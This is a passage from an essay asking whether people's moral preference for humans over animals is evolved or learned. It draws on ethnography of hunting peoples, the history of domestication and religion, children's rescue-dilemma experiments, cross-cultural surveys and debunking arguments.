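Being a person in this sense is also different from having interests that count. The anthropologist Irving Hallowell asked an old Ojibwa man in Canada whether all the stones around them were alive. The man thought for a long time and answered, "No! But some are." A stone can't starve or feel pain, so he probably didn't mean that its interests counted as much as his own.

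Some anthropologists have read talk of animal persons as symbolism. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology cites Claude Lévi-Strauss's contrast between animals as "good to eat" and as "good to think" with, and dates approaches that treat animals as real participants in social life to around 2000. Ingold finds it arrogant to insist that hunters mistake a metaphor for reality. For the cultural account, it is enough that people believe animals are persons, and those who handle bones carefully and blame a snakebite on their own greed do seem to believe it.

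These cases show that not every culture teaches a sharp divide, but people who aren't taught one may still see a difference. Neldner, Maurits and colleagues found in *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind* that people in nearly all of 33 communities tended to deny that animals think the way humans do, so some sense of a divide may be very common.

### Persons who get eaten

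One objection to the cultural account is that the Cree and the Achuar kill and eat the animals they call persons. A Cree hunter who kills a moose respectfully has done nothing wrong, but respect would not excuse him for killing his neighbor. If every society treats an animal's death as less serious than a human's, people with very different doctrines may share the same preference for humans.

Killing an animal doesn't by itself reveal a species discount. Let *a* be what an animal loses by dying, *h* what people lose by going without its meat, and *w* the weight they give to the animal's interests. Someone who simply compared the two losses would kill the animal if

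*w* × *a* < *h*

Suppose *h* is 5. If *a* is 10, only someone with a *w* below 0.5 would kill the animal. But a hunter who believes the animal will soon be alive again might put *a* at 1, and could kill it even while giving its interests full weight. One moose can also feed many people. So the hunter may act like a butcher but have quite different values.

Belief in rebirth can't be the whole explanation, though, because many peoples think that human souls also survive death or return, yet still regard killing a neighbor as a terrible wrong. The hunter can answer that the moose was willing and the neighbor wasn't, but according to Ingold, hunters take a successful kill as proof that the animal was willing. Requiring consent protects animals very little if every successful kill counts as proof of it, and nobody would accept a successful murder as proof that the victim consented. This difference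 in standards is probably the best reason to suspect that a shared preference for humans underlies these beliefs.

Defenders of the cultural account can reply that using someone while owing them duties is different from discounting their interests. A woman who accepts a kidney from her brother benefits from his injury, but she needn't think his health matters less than hers. She would wrong him if she took the kidney by force or threw it away. The Cree hunter has similar duties, which depend on need and forbid waste. A factory farmer has no comparable duty to the pig, and may not think the pig can be wronged.

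The reply shows that meat-eaters don't all have the same attitude to animals. But the Cree hunter's duties, like the laws against cruelty, show only that *w* is above 0, because people can have duties to someone whose interests they still discount. A master could owe his servants food and shelter and still value their lives far below his own.

Hunters also don't always treat animals as they say they should. The anthropologist Robert Brightman, whose work on the Cree is cited by Ingold, argued from historical records that Cree hunters had sometimes killed many more animals than they could use. They apparently believed that animals given the proper rites would return in undiminished numbers. If so, the doctrine could encourage killing as well as restrain it.

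Even a hunter who keeps every rule may do so out of prudence. He believes that offended animals can bring him bad luck, or stay away and leave his family hungry. That makes them something like partners who can refuse and punish, which is what the cooperation account requires for moral standing. Moose can't actually bargain, but a hunter who believes they can has a reason to treat them well. The ethnography therefore gives the cooperation account some unexpected support, and suggests that moral standing depends on the power people think animals have.

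Animal persons also differ from the animals of Western animal rights theory. In *Zoopolis* (2011), the philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka propose making domesticated animals citizens, and they think their model is compatible with indigenous ideas. Nadasdy (2016), in *First Nations, Citizenship and Animals*, argues that the model is in many ways the opposite of what northern indigenous peoples know and do. These peoples already include animals in their political society, but as members who give themselves as food, whereas Donaldson and Kymlicka give animals a right not to be killed.

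### Domestication

If hunters once respected animals as persons, farming is the earliest candidate for what changed that view. People began keeping livestock roughly 10,000 years ago, and Ingold thinks this replaced trust with domination. Herders may care for their animals attentively, but they decide when the animals move, breed and die, and they assume the animals can't care for them in return. They use whips, harnesses and hobbles rather than waiting, as a hunter does, for an animal to present itself. Ingold compares livestock to dependants in a patriarch's household, who have his protection but no authority.

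This mechanism could have lowered animals' rank without setting the human species apart. Ingold describes a study of the Sumerian state of Lagash, in the third millennium BC, where the temple kept captured women to weave and cattle for milk. In both groups, the managers kept the daughters to continue the line and castrated the sons. The men then hauled boats upriver and the oxen pulled plows. The Romans classed both slaves and cattle as instruments, distinguishing slaves by their ability to speak. Ingold knows of no pastoral people who put animals in a separate realm from humans. People in these societies ranked others by who controlled whom, so an animal's low position was closer to a slave's than to an object's.

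James Serpell's *In the Company of Animals* (1986) suggests that believing animals are inferior eases the distress farmers feel at killing animals they have come to know. The belief would then be more a consequence of farming than a cause of it.

Other researchers doubt that keeping animals has to mean dominating them. *Animal Domestication, World History and Multispecies Relations* (2026) presents Vinciane Despret, Donna Haraway and Jocelyne Porcher as critics of that idea. Natasha Fijn did fieldwork with herders in Mongolia and found that they thought of their relationship with their animals as reciprocal, much as Ingold's northern hunters do. Some critics reverse Ingold's contrast, pointing out that wild animals run from hunters, whereas a cow that lets someone milk her every day seems to trust that person.

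The Nayaka have recently added crops and livestock to hunting and gathering, which offers a rare chance to see what happens when hunter-gatherers take up farming. In *How persons become things* (2014), Bird-David and Danny Naveh report that the Nayaka now approach animals as fellow beings on some occasions and as objects on others. The difference depends on who approaches the animal, when and for what purpose, not on whether it comes from the forest or the farm. The Nayaka tend to see things rather than persons where production has moved further from consumption, as when people no longer eat food soon after getting it.

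This is good evidence that an economic change can alter how people see animals within a few decades, although there is no comparison group and other parts of Nayaka life were changing too. The same people hold both attitudes, which is evidence against a single turning point. Briefly seeing an elephant as an object may be an old human ability that people have more occasions to use when they farm.

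### Philosophers, priests and preachers

Greek philosophers produced some of the earliest surviving arguments for human priority. Aristotle wrote in the fourth century BC that plants exist for the sake of animals and animals for the sake of humans. The Stoics later held that humans owe animals no justice because animals lack reason. Plutarch and Porphyry disagreed, defending the intelligence of animals and arguing against eating them. Greeks had been sacrificing and eating oxen for centuries before Aristotle, so his argument can't be the origin of the practice.

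In "The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis" (1967), the historian Lynn White blamed the ecological crisis on Christianity, calling it "the most anthropocentric religion the world has seen". In Genesis, God gives humans dominion over every living thing, but White's explanation depends more on the pagan beliefs that Christianity replaced. Pagans believed that every tree, stream and hill had a guardian spirit, which people had to placate before they cut down the tree or dammed the stream. Once the Church had persuaded people that there were no such spirits, they could exploit nature without worrying about its feelings.

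White's essay is mainly about technology and the environment, and its argument is weaker when applied to animals. Pagans who made offerings to a spring also sacrificed cattle. O'Neill and Petrinovich's results from Taiwan suggest that human priority is common outside Christendom too. Christianity may have removed some of the conditions on killing animals, but it's unlikely to have created the belief that humans come first.

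Descola also traces the Western divide to Greek ideas of nature, the Christian idea of creation, and the modern ideas of nature and culture. This gradual history is more believable than a single turning point. However, it is mostly a history of what educated people wrote, and a medieval shepherd could have lived his whole life without hearing any of it except the Christian part.

Keith Thomas comes closer to ordinary opinion in *Man and the Natural World* (1983), which covers England from about 1500 to 1800. At the start of this period, preachers taught that God had made every animal for some human purpose. William Byrd, a Virginia landowner, guessed that even horseflies existed so that people would sharpen their wits by guarding against them. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes argued that animals lack reason and work like machines, and some of his followers denied that they could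 feel pain. Thomas thinks this doctrine appealed to people largely because it excused how they already treated animals.

But early modern Europe is a poor candidate for the origin of the belief in human supremacy. Thomas mainly describes how confidence in that belief declined as naturalists studied animals for their own sake and more families kept pets. By 1800, many educated people no longer thought that the world existed only for them. They still ate beef, which suggests that the justification for ranking humans above animals can weaken a good deal without much effect on the ranking.

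### Industrial farming

Ingold argues that Western thinkers called animals mere objects long before anyone treated them that way. Most of these thinkers had little practical contact with animals, apart from the odd pet. A farmer who whips an ox knows that it has a will, because he is using the whip to overcome it. In Ingold's view, people began treating animals as objects in practice only with industrial livestock farming. A worker in charge of thousands of chickens can't learn their temperaments and doesn't need their cooperation.

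Large-scale confinement of farm animals spread in the twentieth century, far too late to have created human priority. It could have led people to give these animals' interests less weight, by ending the daily contact through which farmers knew them as individuals. Or people may always have given them this little weight, and earlier farmers lacked the sheds, feed and antibiotics to confine them on this scale. People who have never visited a farm aren't obviously more indifferent to pigs than farmers were in 1800, and many are less indifferent.

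### How recent is recent?

The candidates range from a few generations ago to several hundred. The table counts 25 years as a generation.

| Turning point | Years ago | Generations ago | What probably changed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping livestock | About 10,000 | 400 | The ranking of animals under human control |
| Greek philosophy | About 2,400 | 95 | The justification |
| Christianity in the Roman Empire | About 1,700 | 70 | The justification, and respect for spirits in nature |
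| Descartes and his followers | About 400 | 16 | The divide, among the educated |
| Industrial farming | Under 100 | 3 or 4 | How people treat farm animals |

The justification from Genesis is clearly recent, since it can't be older than the text. Belief in a divide between humans and animals is plausibly recent too in its strict version, which holds that animals have little or no inner life. That version is a few centuries old and was never universal, even in Europe.

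Domestication is the only serious candidate for the origin of the ranking. A ranking that began with farming ten thousand years ago would be recent relative to our species, since that is about 3 percent of the time since *Homo sapiens* appeared. But ten thousand years is long enough for some natural selection. The ability of many adults to digest milk spread after people began keeping livestock, and a change in attitudes to animals could in principle have spread by selection too. A recent origin therefore makes a cultural explanation more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

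It's also hard to establish what people thought before farming. The Cree and Nayaka whom anthropologists met in the last century aren't relics of the Stone Age, since their ancestors had as long a history as anyone else's, and the Cree had traded furs with Europeans for centuries. Animal burials and carefully arranged bones are more direct evidence, and they suggest that some ancient hunters also regarded animals as sentient agents. Archaeologists can tell from bones that hunters honored a bear, but not whether the hunters would have saved the bear before a child.

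### How children would learn it

A learned belief has to pass from one generation to the next, and the most direct way is for adults to tell children that it's true. Children can't check whether pigs have souls, and a Cree child can't check whether a moose will remember an insult, so they have to take someone's word for it. This explains doctrines well, because it's hard to see how else anyone would come to believe them. It explains the ranking less well, because few parents put it into words.

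Children can also learn the ranking from what adults do. In *Is speciesism inevitable?*, Piazza, a psychologist writing for the Vegan Society, notes that children have usually been eating meat for years by the time they learn that people slaughter animals for it. Piazza adds that animals in children's books and television tend to have human problems, such as being teased at school, and that few books depict farming honestly. A Cree child who watches adults treat an animal's bones with care learns a different view of animals in the same way.

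Language may teach the ranking even when nobody means to. Leach, Kitchin and colleagues (2022), in *Speciesism in everyday language*, analyzed billions of English words from conversations, films, books and websites. They used word embeddings, a method in which a computer gives each word a position in a space of many dimensions and moves words closer together if they appear in similar contexts. The researchers then measured whether words for humans were closer than words for animals to words of concern, such as "care", as opposed to words of indifference, such as "apathy". The score for each word is

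average similarity to concern words − average similarity to indifference words

If "child" has an average similarity of 0.40 to the concern words and 0.25 to the indifference words, its score is the difference, 0.15. If "pig" has 0.22 and 0.20, its score is only 0.02. Leach and colleagues did the same with words for having value and lacking it. On these measures, English words for humans are more closely associated with concern and value than words for many other animals, and words for pets more than words for most other animals. One of their collections contained about 6,500 conversations between parents and children whose average age was just under three.

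These associations are hard to interpret. "Care" may be close to "person" because people *give* care, not because writers think only people deserve it. Adults who already put humans first would also produce such patterns, whatever the source of their preference. The study shows that children hear language that associates humans with concern, but not that hearing it changes what they value.

Law can change a people's relationship with animals faster than language can. Until the middle of the twentieth century, the indigenous peoples of the Yukon, in northwestern Canada, traveled long distances to hunt and gained access to land and game through kinship. Nadasdy's *Imposing Territoriality* describes their negotiations with the Canadian government for control of their land. They filed a claim in 1973 and reached a framework agreement twenty years later. To be heard, they had to argue in terms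 that lawyers and officials understood. The treaties gave them real powers but defined those powers in terms of property and territory, and Nadasdy thinks this necessarily alters how people relate to the animals on the land. The treaties also took people out of the bush and into offices, where they became professional managers.

Nadasdy's evidence suggests how a society could stop treating animals as persons without anyone arguing that they aren't. But the evidence is about institutions, so it doesn't show that anyone in the Yukon now gives moose less moral weight than their grandparents did.

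## What children and comparisons across cultures show

If children learn from adults to put humans first, the youngest children should do it least, and children's priorities should differ between societies that treat animals differently. The evolutionary accounts also lead to predictions about age and culture, but less specific ones.

| Account | When the preference should appear | How it should vary between societies |
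|---|---|---|
| Kin | Very early, once children respond to human features | Little |
| Coalition | By about age five, when children already favor their own groups | With how often people think of humans as a group |
| Cooperation | Gradually, as children learn who can return favors and keep promises | With how much people depend on using animals |
| Cultural | As children notice how adults treat animals and what they believe | A great deal, and some societies might lack it |

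None of these predictions is strict, because an evolved trait can appear late and a learned one can appear early. Beards are an evolved trait but don't grow until the teens, and children have learned their parents' accent by age four.

### Dogs, pigs and sinking boats

In a 2021 study, Wilks and Caviola told 207 American children aged 5 to 9 that two boats were sinking and they could save only one. One boat held people and the other held dogs or pigs, in varying numbers. A group of 222 adults answered the same questions.

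When asked to choose between saving one person and one dog, 35 percent of the children chose the person, 28 percent chose the dog and the rest couldn't decide. Among the adults, 85 percent chose the person and 8 percent the dog. Most of the children, 71 percent, would let one person drown to save 100 dogs. Children valued pigs less than dogs, but only 57 percent chose one person over one pig, compared with 93 percent of adults.

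The children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent people, dogs and pigs are and how much they can suffer. In a second experiment, the researchers asked what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. The gap between children and adults was about as large, so the children weren't just saying which animals they liked.

In the first experiment, children who regularly spent time with a dog leaned slightly toward saving dogs over people, while other children leaned toward people. Spending time with dogs may have caused the difference, or families who are fond of animals may be more likely to have a dog. The preference for humans didn't grow between the ages of 5 and 9. This counts slightly against the cultural account, since children learn a good deal in those years about where meat comes from.

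A later experiment in Poland replaced the boats with a runaway trolley and Lego figures. Children favored humans, but again less than adults did. When the choice was between one human and one dog, 58 percent of the children and 83 percent of the adults saved the human. With a chimpanzee in place of the dog, the figures rose to 72 and 89 percent. This is evidence against both forms of the kin account, because chimpanzees are more closely related to us than dogs are and look more like us.

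### The magical snowfall

These experiments don't show why children favor humans less than adults do. Children may care less about species itself. Or they may care about species as much as adults do but give less weight to intelligence, which is one of adults' reasons for saving the human. They might even prefer the less intelligent individual because it seems more helpless.

Caviola and Wilks designed the two experiments in *Becoming speciesist* to tell these possibilities apart. They tested 122 Americans (58 children and 64 adults) and then 185 people in Spain (94 children and 91 adults). The children were 6 to 10 years old.

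Participants first heard a story in which a magical snowfall long ago changed the minds of people and monkeys at random, making some very clever and others much less so. Their descendants inherited the change. A picture showed a person and a monkey of one color who were both "really smart" and exactly as smart as each other. They could speak, solve difficult puzzles and plan for the future. A person and a monkey of another color could do none of these things. The researchers added that all of them felt emotions and pain equally and could easily survive on their own. The researchers excluded anyone who answered the same comprehension question wrong twice.

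The participants then chose which of two sinking boats to save, each with one passenger, or could say they couldn't decide. The table gives the percentage who saved the first passenger minus the percentage who saved the second. A score of +100 would mean everyone saved the first.

| First passenger, second passenger | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
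| *A person and a monkey* | | | | |
| Smart person, less smart monkey | +77 | −12 | +71 | +27 |
| Smart person, equally smart monkey | +62 | +14 | +60 | +18 |
| Less smart person, less smart monkey | +58 | −3 | +56 | +22 |
| Less smart person, smart monkey | +16 | −5 | +16 | −19 |
| Smart person, monkey smarter than any person | +20 | −41 | +9 | −45 |
| *Two of the same species* | | | | |
| Smart person, less smart person | +50 | 0 | +37 | +31 |
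| Smart monkey, less smart monkey | +52 | +19 | +48 | +34 |

When the person and the monkey had equal minds, adults in both countries strongly favored the person. The Spanish children leaned slightly toward the person, and the American children showed no clear preference. Children therefore seem to give less weight to species itself than adults do, as Caviola and Wilks conclude.

Intelligence mattered to children too. The Spanish children favored the smarter of two people or two monkeys about as much as the Spanish adults did. The American children did so less than the American adults, and were evenly split between a smart person and a less smart one. Pity for the less intelligent explains little of this, because although American children were slightly more willing to save a monkey from drowning over a smart person when the monkey was less smart, the difference wasn't statistically significant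 and the Spanish children didn't show it.

A score near zero can also mean that children were choosing at random. The spread of the answers implies that about nine in ten Spanish children picked a boat in most of these dilemmas instead of saying they couldn't decide. Random picks would pull all their scores toward zero. In another set of dilemmas, the Spanish children didn't even clearly prefer saving five less smart people to saving one smart person. But random choice can't explain why children in both countries favored the monkey by more than 40 points when it was smarter than any person. Adults still leaned toward the person in that case.

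The Spanish and American adults gave nearly identical answers, even though Caviola and Wilks had chosen countries that differ in some customs, such as bullfighting and the importance of ham in Spain. Either those customs matter little, or the two cultures are too similar in other ways for the comparison to show whether culture matters. The Spanish children favored people somewhat more than the American children did, but they were almost two years older on average, so the difference could be due to age.

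### Five monkeys and the size of the discount

The Spanish participants also chose between one individual and five. Their choices help estimate the size of the species discount when mental capacity is equal, which the *Humans first* experiments couldn't do. Adults were evenly split between one less smart person and five equally limited monkeys. They leaned toward five smart monkeys over one smart person by 16 points, but that is not clearly different from an even split.

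If the adults were adding up lives, the typical adult treated one monkey's life as worth about a fifth of a person's (*w* ≈ 0.2), a discount of 80 percent. Saving one human over 100 dogs implies a far larger discount, part of which may reflect a belief that dogs lose less by dying.

The 80 percent estimate is rough because it comes from 91 people in one country, and an even split could also mean that some people always save the human and others always save the larger number. But the estimate suggests that species alone accounts for a smaller discount than adults' ordinary choices imply.

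The snowfall experiments also bear on the cooperation account. If people cared only about possible partners, they would save a monkey who can talk and plan over a person who can do neither, because only the monkey could keep a promise. Adults instead favored the person slightly, by 16 points in each country, compared with about 60 when the monkey and the person had equal minds. The abilities that a partner needs can therefore nearly cancel adults' favoritism toward humans, whatever its source.

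### Moral concern can narrow with age

In *When development constricts our moral circle*, Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) argue that children's moral concern narrows in some areas as they grow up, and that the findings about animals are one example. Many psychologists and philosophers have instead described moral development as a widening circle, in which children care first about their families and come to see that strangers matter too as they learn to reason.

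In one study, children aged 5 to 10 in five countries heard about a child who was hungry or had fallen over. The researchers asked whether a bystander had to help if the bystander was the child's parent, a friend or a stranger. The youngest children in every country thought all three had to. In Germany and the United States, older children thought only the parent had to. Older children in India and Japan generally still thought friends and strangers had to help as well, and in Uganda older children thought so even more than younger ones.

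The pattern for distance is similar in the United States. Younger children were more likely than older children and adults to say that a bystander had to help someone far away. The younger children pointed to how serious the situation was ("She might have broken her leg"), while older children more often said that people can choose what they want to do.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the kin account, which would suggest that the youngest children distinguish most strongly between family and strangers. The findings are not decisive, because a child who thinks a stranger must help has not said whom the stranger should help *first*. Marshall and colleagues also limit their argument to judgments. Studies of children's behavior have mixed results, and in some of them older children give more to strangers than younger children do.

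Marshall and colleagues suggest three explanations for the narrowing. Adults may teach young children to be kind to everyone, and children may then pick up narrower norms as they get older. Older children may also better understand what friendship, family and distance involve, or that helping one person can mean not helping another. Understanding this trade-off can explain why children become choosier, but not why they choose humans over animals. They would also need a reason to rank humans first, whether learned or already present.

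The results from Uganda, India and Japan are the best evidence here for cultural learning, since children started with similar views that later diverged. But these results concern duties to other people. Nobody has yet shown the same divergence in views about animals, and the studies comparing children's and adults' willingness to save animals all come from Western countries.

### What happens in adolescence

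If the preference is still weak at 9 and strong in adults, it must strengthen in between. In *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* (2025), McGuire, Bagus and colleagues asked 100 British children aged 9 to 11, 76 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and 113 adults whether it is okay to eat animals, and why. The children were more often opposed or ambivalent than the adolescents and adults, and they relied less on the arguments that eating meat is natural or that humane slaughter makes it acceptable.

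McGuire and colleagues think people may use such arguments to relieve the discomfort of eating animals while caring about them. This fits the view that beliefs about animals' status develop from the habit of eating animals. But a person can think eating meat is acceptable without putting humans first in a rescue, so the study shows a change in a related belief rather than in the species discount itself.

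The timing fits more than one explanation. British children start secondary school at about 11, where they meet new norms, but many also enter puberty around then. A preference for humans could have evolved to strengthen at the age when young people begin to hunt, fight and form alliances. There is no direct evidence for this, but the preference's late appearance alone doesn't rule it out.

Children also don't always follow their families. McGuire and colleagues describe an earlier study of American children aged 6 to 10 who had given up meat on their own, out of concern for animals, while their parents still ate it. These children thought it acceptable for people who had made no such commitment to eat meat. They had apparently learned that diet is a matter of personal choice.

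### Do children start with humans at the center?

Jaquet's account, which relies on coalitional psychology, requires that people learn to divide humans from animals early and easily. Jaquet says there is strong evidence that this division is "both universal and innate", and cites 1985 work by the psychologist Susan Carey. Later researchers have disputed the most influential finding from that work.

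*Humans (really) are animals*, an article about children's picture books, explains Carey's method. She told children that a person or a dog had an unfamiliar body part, such as an "omentum", and asked which other creatures had one. Four-year-olds who heard that a person had an omentum thought that many animals did, while those who heard that a dog had one extended it to far fewer. Older children and adults generalized broadly from either. For decades, psychologists took this to mean that children first understand animals by comparing them to humans, and later replace this with a biological view in which humans are one species among many.

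In 2010, Patricia Herrmann, Sandra Waxman and Douglas Medin reported that American city children reasoned this way at age five but not at age three. If three-year-olds don't reason this way, human-centered thinking can't be the starting point, and city children must acquire it between those ages. In *Human-centeredness is Not a Universal Feature of Young Children's Reasoning* (2010), Medin, Waxman and colleagues likewise argue that culture and experience shape how children reason about living things. According to Neldner and colleagues, children in rural areas of Western countries and in several indigenous communities in the Americas, including the Menominee of Wisconsin, group living things by biological kind as early as age four.

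City children may get the human-centered view partly from stories in which bears wear clothes and go to school. *Humans (really) are animals* reports that reading picture books can influence how five-year-olds see the relation between humans and other animals. A belief that a picture book can change is unlikely to be a fixed part of the mind, though a brief change in a test doesn't show where the belief first came from.

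Even without this later research, Carey's result would be weak support for Jaquet's argument. A child who hears that people have an omentum and concludes that dogs do too is treating humans as the model for other animals, which is nearly the opposite of putting animals in an out-group. Jaquet also cites young children's denial that humans are animals, but children may deny this partly because the word "animal" in everyday English usually excludes humans.

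Jaquet could give up the claim about innateness and still defend the coalition account. Marshall and colleagues cite evidence that even infants recognize animals as different from people, and people need only notice a difference to favor one side of it. But infants also notice the difference between a cup and a ball, so the account still needs evidence that children treat the difference between people and animals as one between "us" and "them". By the preschool years, children favor their own group even when an experimenter has just invented it. If they saw humanity as their group, they should favor it strongly at 5 or 6, but they don't in the rescue experiments.

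### Animal minds in 33 communities

Neldner and colleagues conducted the widest comparison of children's beliefs about animals. They interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents aged 4 to 17, and 190 adults, in 33 urban and rural communities across 15 countries, from Germany and Japan to Zambia, Peru and Syria. The communities included two groups of foragers in Africa.

Local interviewers asked whether animals have thoughts and whether they have feelings. They then asked people who said yes whether animals think or feel "like humans" or whether it is "different for animals." People answered in their own words, and coders sorted the answers into categories. The table shows what the researchers' statistical model predicts for a child of the study's average age, just under 11.

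| Question | Thoughts | Feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Animals have them | 88% | 97% |
| *If so, they are:* | | |
| The same as in humans | 9% | 65% |
| Partly the same | 13% | 18% |
| Different | 78% | 17% |

Children almost everywhere said that animals' thoughts differ from human ones, and this hardly changed between the ages of 4 and 17. The exceptions were a rural community in the Republic of the Congo and one in Colombia, where children were more likely to say "the same". Adults mostly said "different" too, though less often in rural communities (57 percent) than in urban ones (80 percent). Opinions about feelings varied more. Adults in 11 communities were more likely to say that animals' feelings are the same as humans', and adults in 10 were more likely to say they are different.

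Neldner and colleagues call the belief in unique human thought potentially universal, and ask whether it is innate or whether children learn it very early. A simpler possibility is that people everywhere can see that it's true. No animal that a child in Zambia or Switzerland has met can talk, tell a story or plan a wedding. People in every society also believe that fire burns, and this doesn't require an instinct, because people in similar circumstances can learn the same thing independently.

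The coding makes the agreement look somewhat stronger than it is. One 16-year-old in Zambia said that animals are different because "they don't speak our language", but added that they understand. The coders counted this as "different", although the answer falls well short of claiming that animals have inferior minds. Seven coders who sorted the same answers about similarity agreed only moderately with one another.

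A person can believe that human minds are unique without believing that human interests come first. A Cree hunter can think that a moose reasons in its own way and still regard it as a person to whom he owes duties. The two beliefs also seem to change differently with age. As children in most of the communities got older, they became more likely to say that animals have thoughts and feelings, but in the Western rescue experiments, adults prefer humans more strongly than children do. If both trends hold in the same children, they come to favor humans more while attributing richer minds to animals, so a falling opinion of animals' minds can't explain the growing preference.

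### The Moral Machine

The broadest evidence on moral priority itself comes from *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, which found a strong preference for sparing humans over animals. Visitors to a website, from 233 countries and territories, decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Some of the choices were between people and pets.

The result is strong evidence against the view that human priority is peculiar to the West, and it agrees with Petrinovich's results from Taiwan. But the preference was noticeably weaker in a group of mostly Latin American countries. Visitors also spared dogs slightly more often than criminals. The coalition account explains this quite well, since a criminal has broken the group's rules and a dog is often part of the family.

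The people who played the game about self-driving cars had internet access and an interest in technology, and they tended to be young men, so they weren't a random sample of humanity. Hardly any can have grown up as hunter-gatherers or without contact with modern states and markets. Like the Taiwanese students, nearly all of them live in societies that farm and eat animals, so they may have learned to rank humans first.

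### A weak preference that culture strengthens

Wilks and Caviola propose that people may have a weak, unlearned tendency to favor humans, perhaps similar to the tendency to favor one's own tribe. They attribute adults' much stronger preference to a socially acquired "ideology" in which humans are morally special and animals are not. Young city children rarely see slaughter or animal experiments, and they meet animals mostly as lovable characters. On this account, they adopt the ideology as teenagers, when they learn more about how people use animals.

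This explains why Polish and Spanish children favored humans somewhat, and American children favored them over pigs, but adults in each country favored them far more. It also explains why societies disagree about which animals to eat and which to treat as sacred. Wilks and Caviola found that older adults favored humans over dogs more than younger adults did. They suggest that attitudes have shifted since the animal rights movement began in the 1970s, making people who grew up later less speciesist. People might also become more speciesist as they age, and testing everyone only once can't show which explanation is right.

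There is little evidence for the unlearned part. A five-year-old has already spent years eating animals, hearing adults talk about them and watching whom adults rush to comfort, so even a weak preference at that age could be learned. Children also value pigs less than dogs, which suggests that they have already learned something. The American children in the 2021 study showed no overall preference for humans over dogs, so a friendly animal can easily outweigh any inborn tendency that might exist.

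The learned part is more plausible but also unproven. Comparisons between children and adults don't rule out the opposite account, in which children learn the weak preference from their families and the strong one matures at puberty. The main reasons to doubt the opposite account are that older children's views about helping strangers changed in different directions in different countries, and that how adults treat an animal depends heavily on local custom. Puberty is unlikely to explain why people in one country are willing to eat dogs and people in another are horrified by the idea.

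The mixed account also needs an explanation of what culture adds. Culture could add a reason for favoring humans, such as the belief that humans have souls or that animals feel little, which some people might give up if they came to think it false. Or it could add a habit of feeling that a human death is worse, which may not depend on any particular belief. The boat experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because they record only whom people saved. But a mistaken belief about animal pain is at most part of the explanation, since adults favored people even over monkeys that could suffer just as much.

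### A study that would separate the accounts

Wilks and Caviola suggest studying when the preference strengthens in adolescence, and whether it strengthens earlier where children see more of how people use animals. One study could address both questions by following the same children from about age 4 to 18 in communities that differ in how much of this children see. These might include city families who buy their meat in shops, herding families whose children help with slaughter, Jain families who have been vegetarian for generations, and hunters who regard some animals as persons.

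The researchers could use the snowfall story at every age and vary the number of monkeys. If the story makes sense in every community, this would show how each child's discount changes when mental capacity is equal. They would also record when each child learned where meat comes from, what the adults around the child say about animals, and when the child reached puberty.

If the preference is an evolved trait that strengthens with puberty, it should do so at about the same stage everywhere, including among Jains. If children learn it, it should strengthen early in herding families, later in cities and perhaps very little among Jains. The mixed account predicts that all children start with the same slight preference for humans and differ more as they get older.

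Following children from age 4 would not explain their slight lean toward humans, because by then they have had time to learn it. Researchers would have to test infants, for example by checking whether they prefer a puppet that helps a person over one that helps a dog. If the preference is unlearned, babies from meat-eating and vegetarian homes should show the same preference. However, babies who have spent most of their lives looking at human faces may prefer the first puppet only because people are more familiar to them.

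Adaptive plasticity is harder to distinguish from ordinary learning, because both predict that children raised in different surroundings will develop different preferences. Researchers would have to study people who change surroundings, as with adults who move from farms to cities, but ideally they would study siblings of different ages who move together. If an evolved mechanism sets the preference in early childhood, the move should change the younger sibling's preference and leave the older one's mostly unchanged.

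## Whether an evolved or a learned origin discredits the preference

Even if researchers found out exactly where the preference for humans comes from, someone who puts humans first could still ask why this should change their mind. Every belief has a cause, and many causes give no reason to doubt the belief. Most people believe that the Earth goes around the Sun only because someone told them so, and they're right. A debunking argument has to show that a belief came about in a way that gives people no reason to trust it.

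### How a debunking argument works

Jaquet gives the example of Pam, who comes home after a night out and sees a kangaroo sitting at her kitchen table. She concludes that a kangaroo has broken in. Then she remembers that she has eaten hallucinogenic mushrooms that make people see marsupials in particular. A kangaroo might still have broken in, but what she sees is no longer a good reason to think so.

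If Pam had a perfectly reliable burglar alarm that had stayed silent all night, the silence would be evidence that there was no kangaroo. Philosophers call such evidence a *rebutting* defeater. The mushrooms are only an *undercutting* defeater, because they take away Pam's reason for believing there was a kangaroo without giving her a reason to deny it. Debunking arguments only undercut, so even if one succeeds against the belief that humans matter more, the belief could still be true.

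Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives these arguments a standard form:

- *Causal premise:* A person believes *p* because of process *X*.
- *Epistemic premise:* *X* does not track the truth about *p*.
- *Conclusion:* The person's belief in *p* is unjustified.

For a belief's origin to discredit it, a process that doesn't track the truth, such as flipping a coin, has to explain the belief without leaving room for anything that does track the truth. This causal premise is harder to establish than it looks. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but this doesn't discredit relativity, because he also had good scientific reasons for believing it.

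Kahane also warns against citing a belief's origins to avoid answering the arguments for it. One suggestion is that Karl Marx's ideas on alienation came from a painful skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. Even if that is right, anyone who rejects his theory still has to answer the reasons he gave for it. But in ethics people often run out of reasons and fall back on intuition. Richard Posner, the judge who debated Singer, called his own preference for humans "a moral intuition deeper than any reason that could be given for it". If only an intuition supports a belief, discrediting the intuition leaves the belief unsupported.

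Undercutting one intuition can also help decide between two that conflict. Most people feel that humans matter more than other animals. Most also feel that a merely biological difference, such as skin color or sex, can't make one person's suffering matter more than another's. Jaquet (2019) points out that these beliefs are inconsistent, since some humans have no greater mental capacity than some animals, and only species membership, itself a merely biological difference, separates all humans from all animals. If the first belief loses its support, there is reason to keep the second and reject the first. Jaquet can therefore move from an undercutting argument to the conclusion that speciesism is wrong, but only if the belief about biological differences has a better origin.

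Some philosophers would refuse to consider whether the preference's origin discredits it. They believe that humans matter more, and say they are surer of this than of any philosophical argument to the contrary. They follow G. E. Moore, who was surer that he had hands than of any premise in an argument for doubting it. Jaquet (2023), in *Against Moorean Defences of Speciesism*, accepts that this reasoning can be reasonable. But it depends on the confidence being warranted, and someone who learned that a pill had made them confident should stop relying on that confidence.

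### Two reasons to distrust tribalism

The coalition account is the causal premise of Jaquet's argument from tribalism. Jaquet supports the epistemic premise with two separate reasons to think that tribalism is unreliable about morality.

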